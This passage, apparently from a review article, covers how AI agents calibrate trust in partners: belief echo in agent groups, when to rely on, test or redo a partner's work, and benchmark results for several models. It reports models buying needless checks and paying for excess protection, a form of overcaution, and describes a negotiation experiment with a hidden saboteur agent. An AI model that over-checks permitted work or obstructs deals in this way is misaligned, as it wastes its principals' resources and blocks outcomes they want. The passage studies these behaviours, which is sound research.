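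overall precision = private precision + sum over peers of (trust in peer × peer's overall precision)

These trust weights don't have to add up to 1. A weight of 1 means counting all of the peer's stated precision, and 0.5 means counting half of it.

Discounting can limit the echo. If A and B each give the other's reports only half weight, A's log-odds in the example rise by a third in total, and its confidence levels off at 86 per cent instead of climbing towards certainty. The echo stays limited only if a belief comes back weaker after a full trip round the group.

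For one adviser and N−1 people who talk only to the adviser, Qiu and colleagues find that the trip amplifies beliefs when

(N−1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the adviser's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the adviser. With a hundred people, the group crosses this threshold as soon as both exceed 0.1. Their more general theorem implies that in a fully connected group of seven with equal trust, each agent has to count less than one sixth of what each peer reports. A weight that seems cautious between two agents can therefore be too high in a larger group.

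Below the threshold, new measurements eventually bring every agent to the truth. Above it, early opinions gain weight exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the new measurements never outweigh the early opinions. The group then settles, with growing confidence, on a value that is not exactly right, though it could be close to the truth if the early measurements were accurate.

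The researchers also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people and an adviser, using contested opinions from an online forum. The prompts presented the adviser as an expert, but it only summarised what the others believed. Opinions that began in two camps were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This shows that a group can converge when its adviser only repeats the group's own views. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the simulation can't show that the group converged on a falsehood.

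Double counting is hard for an agent to detect during a conversation, because its own opinion, repeated back to it, looks like agreement from another agent. If only two agents, A and B, are talking, B could leave out of its reply whatever it learned from A. This doesn't work if A tells B, B tells C and C tells A, because C doesn't know where B's opinion came from. Each message would have to record the original evidence behind it, so that A can recognise its own contribution and count it only once.

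## Relying, checking and bargaining on the basis of trust

A receiver with calibrated trust in its partner has an accurate estimate of how likely the partner's work is to be right, but it still has to decide whether to use the work, check it, help the partner improve or take over. That choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how many resources each action takes and whether a check could change what the receiver does.

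Suppose a partner's work is right 80 per cent of the time. The receiver can rely on it, buy a test that finds any mistake, or redo the work at a cost of 3. If the test finds a mistake, the receiver pays the same 3 to redo the work.

| Situation | Cost of a mistake | Fee for the test | Expected cost: rely | Expected cost: test first | Expected cost: redo it all | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
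| Low stakes | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | Rely |
| High stakes | 20 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | Test |
| High stakes, expensive test | 20 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 | Redo |
| High stakes, no time to redo | 20 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | impossible | Rely |

The level of trust is the same in all four rows. In the last row, the receiver could do nothing about a mistake, so testing would add a fee without any benefit.

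Helping the partner is more worthwhile when more jobs will follow. Suppose helping adds 2 to the receiver's expected loss and raises the partner's accuracy to 95 per cent. For a single high-stakes job, the expected loss is 1.6 if the receiver tests the answer and 3.0 if it helps the partner and then relies on it. Over ten such jobs, the total is 16 if the receiver tests every job and 12 if it helps once and then relies on the partner.

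### What a check is worth

The value of a check is how much it lowers the expected cost of everything that follows, not counting the check's own fee. The receiver should buy the check only if its value exceeds the fee.

A check has no value if every possible result leads to the same decision. In an earlier example, a receiver was 80 per cent sure of B until a partner with 70 per cent reliability said A, which lowered its confidence to 63 per cent. Suppose it can consult a second, independent source that is right 60 per cent of the time. If that source says A, the receiver's confidence in B falls to 53 per cent, and if it says B, it rises to 72 per cent. The receiver answers B either way, so the consultation is worth nothing, however bad a mistake would be. A source that is right 75 per cent of the time could change the answer. It would lower the chance of a mistake from 37 to 25 per cent,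 which reduces the expected loss by about 1.2 if a mistake means a loss of 10, and by about 12 if it means a loss of 100.

A check can also be useful but cost more than it saves. In a scenario from Chu and Huang, an archive team can test a junior source of counterexamples before the work begins. The test costs 0.30 and lowers the expected cost of the later work by only 0.046, so the expected total cost is 10.262 with the test and 10.009 without it. For the test to break even, all the other costs would have to be about 6.5 times as large. Six of the seven models in the study chose to run the test.

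The same reasoning applies to questions an agent asks a person. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which a solver calculates whether each question was worth asking. The test includes control facts that don't change the agent's plan, so an agent that asks about everything gains nothing by asking about these.

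### Three decisions with known costs

Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios in 23 categories of collaboration, such as resolving conflicting advice, delegating tasks and responding to alarms. In each one, a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner. The prompt gives the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best action exactly:

expected total cost of an action = expected cost now + expected cost of the best choices afterwards

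They worked this out for every possible sequence of actions and outcomes.

One scenario has three jobs. The partner is either strong or weak at each kind of work, with a 70 per cent chance of being strong. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time where it is strong and 30 per cent where it is weak. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12. The receiver can delegate each job to the partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds, which costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 respectively. The first and third jobs are of the same kind, but a software update between them may change how good the partner is at that kind of work.

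A receiver that delegates the first job learns whether the partner succeeds at it. After a success, the partner has a 73.5 per cent chance of succeeding at the third job, so delegating that job has an expected cost of 3.18, which is lower than the backup's 3.50. After a failure, the chance is 51 per cent and the expected cost is 5.88, so the backup is better. A receiver that used the backup for the first job would have no such evidence and should use the backup again for the third. Delegating the first job and acting on the result lowers the expected cost of the third from 3.50 to 3.27 on average. The second job is of another kind, so its outcome should not affect the third decision.

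The table shows how the seven models did across the benchmark. The last three columns cover particular groups of scenarios.

| Model | Correct decisions | All three correct | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Accepted a short-term cost to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
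| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Qwen showed better judgement than their scores suggest, because the scoring program counted any answer it could not read as an error and ended the scenario. At least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors and 49 of Qwen's 158 must have been unreadable answers, judging by the number of decisions these models never reached.

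The models bought 108 needless tests, 61 of which could not have lowered later costs. In these scenarios the receiver has two partners, one of which may later be replaced. The models ran all but one of the needless tests on the partner that was certain to stay. A result about that partner stays relevant for longer, but it was still worth less than the fee.

General caution doesn't fit the last column, though it might explain the extra tests. In one of those 15 scenarios, two advisers each recommend a route. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But a receiver that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, while a receiver that uses one route learns whether that adviser was right. Sonnet and Haiku chose both routes, although over all three decisions starting with both costs 9.28 and relying on one adviser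 costs 8.68.

Sonnet took the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios. Seven of them have a counterpart in which the receiver can buy similar information as an audit, and Sonnet bought the audit in all seven. It readily buys a test when the prompt describes it as one, but overlooks what it could learn from how it divides the work.

Models also helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, a model could help one of two partners at a cost of 0.6. Help would raise the first partner's success rate from 69 to about 85 per cent, or the second's from 55 to 78 per cent. Sonnet helped the second, whose improvement was larger, but helping the first would have led to a lower total cost (12.39 against 14.31) because the later work depended more on that partner.

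### The right reaction with too much protection

To see how models respond to new evidence, Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differ in what the receiver has observed or in the rules behind it. The best action changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their choice in all 36 pairs, but Gemini still chose at least one wrong action in one pair, Sonnet in five and DeepSeek in two.

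In one pair of cases, a partner has worked under a standard contract and its work has either passed or failed a quality check. After a pass, the receiver should keep the standard contract. After a failure, it should switch to a performance contract, which costs more but may get more effort from the partner. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the pass and a guaranteed contract after the failure. They were right to be more cautious after the failure, but they paid for too much protection in both cases. Every model except Sol chose different contracts in the two cases and got at least one of them wrong.

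Testing only whether a model becomes warier after a failure would miss this mistake. Developers also need to compare the model's wariness with the level that the costs justify.

### Fewer checks as a sign of trust

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much an agent pays to check its teammates. Four agents play a series of escape games. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when an agent submits all four answers correctly. Looking at another agent's puzzle costs a coin. An agent that submits a wrong answer dies, but if nobody submits in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

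Three of the four agents run the model under test, and a script controls the fourth. Chen compares how often the model checks its teammates with how often it does so when it remembers nothing from earlier games, to separate a reaction to the partner's record from ordinary caution. When the scripted partner was always right, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made roughly 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks than without that memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 6.2 checks per game to 5.7. The count includes checks on every teammate, so it measures trust in the team as well as in the scripted partner.

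The timing of a partner's failures affected trust. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet 4.6 later aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that partner's puzzle, compared with 24 per cent when the partner failed in games 1 and 5. A receiver that only counted right and wrong answers would treat the two records alike, and one that gave recent answers more weight would be warier of the partner that failed in game 5.

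Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every version of the game. Nobody had submitted an answer in 99 per cent of the cases where its agents died, and this caused their deaths. This is evidence against requiring agents to check everything when delay is harmful, but the game was designed to make delay deadly. Chen concludes that no policy is always best, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to the top with a reliable partner and near the bottom when the partner failed repeatedly.

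A drop in checking shows that a model has responded to a good record, but not whether the remaining checks are worth making. Chu and Huang's calculation adds that information.

### When the model receives the exact probabilities

A model could make bad decisions because it misjudges its partner or because it misuses a correct judgement. To tell these causes apart, Chu and Huang used 24 scenarios in which they gave the models the exact probability of each state the partner could be in. They then compared decisions made after identical histories.

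With the probabilities, the models corrected some mistakes and made new ones. Luna corrected four of its six wrong decisions but made three new mistakes. Haiku corrected six of eight and made five new mistakes. Across all seven models, 18 decisions improved and 10 got worse, out of 396 comparisons with readable answers. Qwen completed 20 of the 24 scenarios correctly instead of 12, but only two of its corrections replaced a readable answer. The models were already right in most cases, which left little room for improvement. Each model had only one attempt per condition, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

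*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports a much larger benefit on a simpler problem. One of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent can either choose a box or look inside one first. Each look multiplies the eventual prize by a factor γ (gamma) below 1. With two boxes, a single look shows which one has the prize and guarantees the agent γ times the full prize, so it should choose without looking only if it is more than γ sure of a box. At γ = 0.7, an agent that is 80 per cent sure should choose, and one that is 60 per cent sure should look.

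With three boxes, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference policy in 23 per cent of cases without the probabilities and 94 per cent with them. It needed to reason before answering, because without reasoning it reached only 20 per cent even with the probabilities. This comparison favours the method more than Chu and Huang's does, because the model had no other way to learn the probabilities. Chu and Huang's models could already calculate them from the rules, and still had to plan up to three decisions ahead.

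### Trust scores in repeated negotiation

In a negotiation, trust also helps an agent predict how others will vote. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiate 20 deals in succession. Each deal settles five issues with four options each, and it passes if four of the five agents accept it. Every agent has private preferences and a minimum score below which it does better with no deal. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail.

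After each game, an agent gives every other party a private trust score between 0 and 1, starting from 0.5. In two of the three methods, the score is a moving average:

new score = 0.7 × old score + 0.3 × rating for the latest game

If a party is rated zero in three consecutive games, its trust score falls from 0.5 to 0.35, then 0.25, then 0.17. The model bases the rating either on a fixed list of five behaviours or on criteria it chooses itself. In the third method, the model counts cooperative and obstructive acts, and a program converts the counts into a score, much as it would with a partner's right and wrong answers. The agent's prompt in the next game includes its scores, so reported trust from one game becomes assigned trust in the next.

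The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning. By the fifth game, the honest agents ranked the saboteur last in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments, compared with 25 per cent for random ranking. Across all games, Gemini did best with its own criteria, at about 98 per cent, and Grok did best with the fixed list, at 96 to 97 per cent. The counting method was the most dependable, never falling below 89 per cent with either model.

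These accurate scores did not significantly increase agreement on their own. The table shows how often the parties reached a deal when models used their own criteria. The last two columns show the results with added instructions on how to use the scores, first with the real scores and then with random ones. Hard bargainers are honest agents prompted to reject offers that barely meet their minimum.

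| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores with instructions | Random scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 33.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% | 55.5% |

*Most of these figures have a margin of error of 5 to 10 points.*

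Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the difference between the agreement rate a model reaches and the highest rate it could reach with the same scores under any instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, but the improvement from any one instruction gives a minimum for the gap. The researchers replayed the scores that Grok had formed without instructions to agents that had instructions. In the group with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the agents had formed their scores. The original scores therefore already contained the information needed for more agreement, but the agents without instructions had not used it.

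The voting rule explains much of this failure. A deal can survive one rejection but not two, and the saboteur usually casts the first. An honest agent that has recognised the saboteur should therefore realise that its own rejection would defeat the deal. Yet with two hard bargainers, about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games included an offer that met every honest party's minimum but failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting against it. For Grok the share was up to 48 per cent. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed that its own vote was decisive in only 0.8 per cent of cases.

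Suppose an agent gets 62 without a deal, has an offer worth 77, and hopes for a later deal worth 92. Rejecting the offer makes sense only if the agent has more than an even chance of getting the later deal. If it expects the saboteur to reject that deal too, it should put the chance lower, because every other party would then have to accept. Its distrust of the saboteur is therefore a reason to accept another party's offer now.

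The instructions included this reasoning, explaining that a deal can survive only one rejection and that a party which always rejects uses it up. With this explanation and the same trust scores, the hard bargainers running Grok turned down fewer acceptable offers. Gemini disregarded its trust scores in 74 to 94 per cent of the cases where its vote was decisive, which may be why it gained less. Kawada and Kellis's models similarly adopted claims they had correctly rejected, but the agents here were also assigned a role that required them to hold out. That role may explain some of the gap between their trust scores and their votes, and a less stubborn agent might have needed less guidance.

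Reaching more deals is an improvement only if the deals are good. Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of games, but about two thirds of the time a party accepted less than its minimum. No party did so in the main experiments, and the instructions that helped Grok also improved the honest parties' average results.

### From known rules to open-ended work

In Chu and Huang's scenarios, the prompt contains every figure the model needs, so a wrong choice cannot come from missing information. The benchmark is therefore good at exposing bad decisions, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would estimate a partner's reliability from verified answers or notice that a partner has changed. Sol's near-perfect score shows that it can work out the consequences of known rules over three decisions. It might do worse on a project with hundreds of decisions and no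 stated probabilities.

The models that bought needless tests might also look better in real work, where a test could reveal that the description of the partner was wrong. In the benchmark, an unnecessary test only wastes its fee. To find out whether the habit is useful, an experimenter would have to include scenarios in which the stated rules are sometimes false.

Uncertainty about costs can matter more than uncertainty about trust. In the opening example, with a test that costs 1, testing beats relying when a mistake costs more than

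3 + 1/(1−r)

where r is the partner's reliability. The threshold is 7 if the partner is right 75 per cent of the time and 9.7 if it is right 85 per cent of the time. A developer who doesn't know whether a mistake would cost 5 or 50 should settle that before trying to measure the partner's reliability more precisely.

When two actions have nearly the same expected cost, a small error in the estimates can change which one appears better, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. In the three-job scenario, the receiver should delegate the last job if the partner's chance of success is above 70.8 per cent. The estimate from the rules is 73.5 per cent. If the true chance were 68 per cent, delegating would have an expected cost of 3.84, compared with 3.50 for not delegating. The share of correct decisions gives this mistake the same weight as any other, so excess cost is a better measure for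 open-ended work. Gemini made fewer wrong decisions than Luna, 66 against 88, but its average excess cost was no lower.

Ding and colleagues offer some evidence from tasks where the probabilities are not known in advance. In one, Qwen3-8B answers factual questions and can look up a document first, for a penalty. The researchers estimated its chance of being right from its stated confidence, corrected against known answers. Giving the model this estimate raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In another task, which required reading files in unknown formats, a separate small model estimated the probabilities, and the reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240. These gains are far smaller than in the box problem, although the model's behaviour became more sensitive to penalties.

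All these tasks still specify the loss attached to each action. Chu and Huang suggest that future systems could connect each available action to its expected loss and consequences, instead of supplying only probabilities. In open-ended work, a person would first have to decide how bad a wrong answer would be, which can't be determined from a partner's track record.
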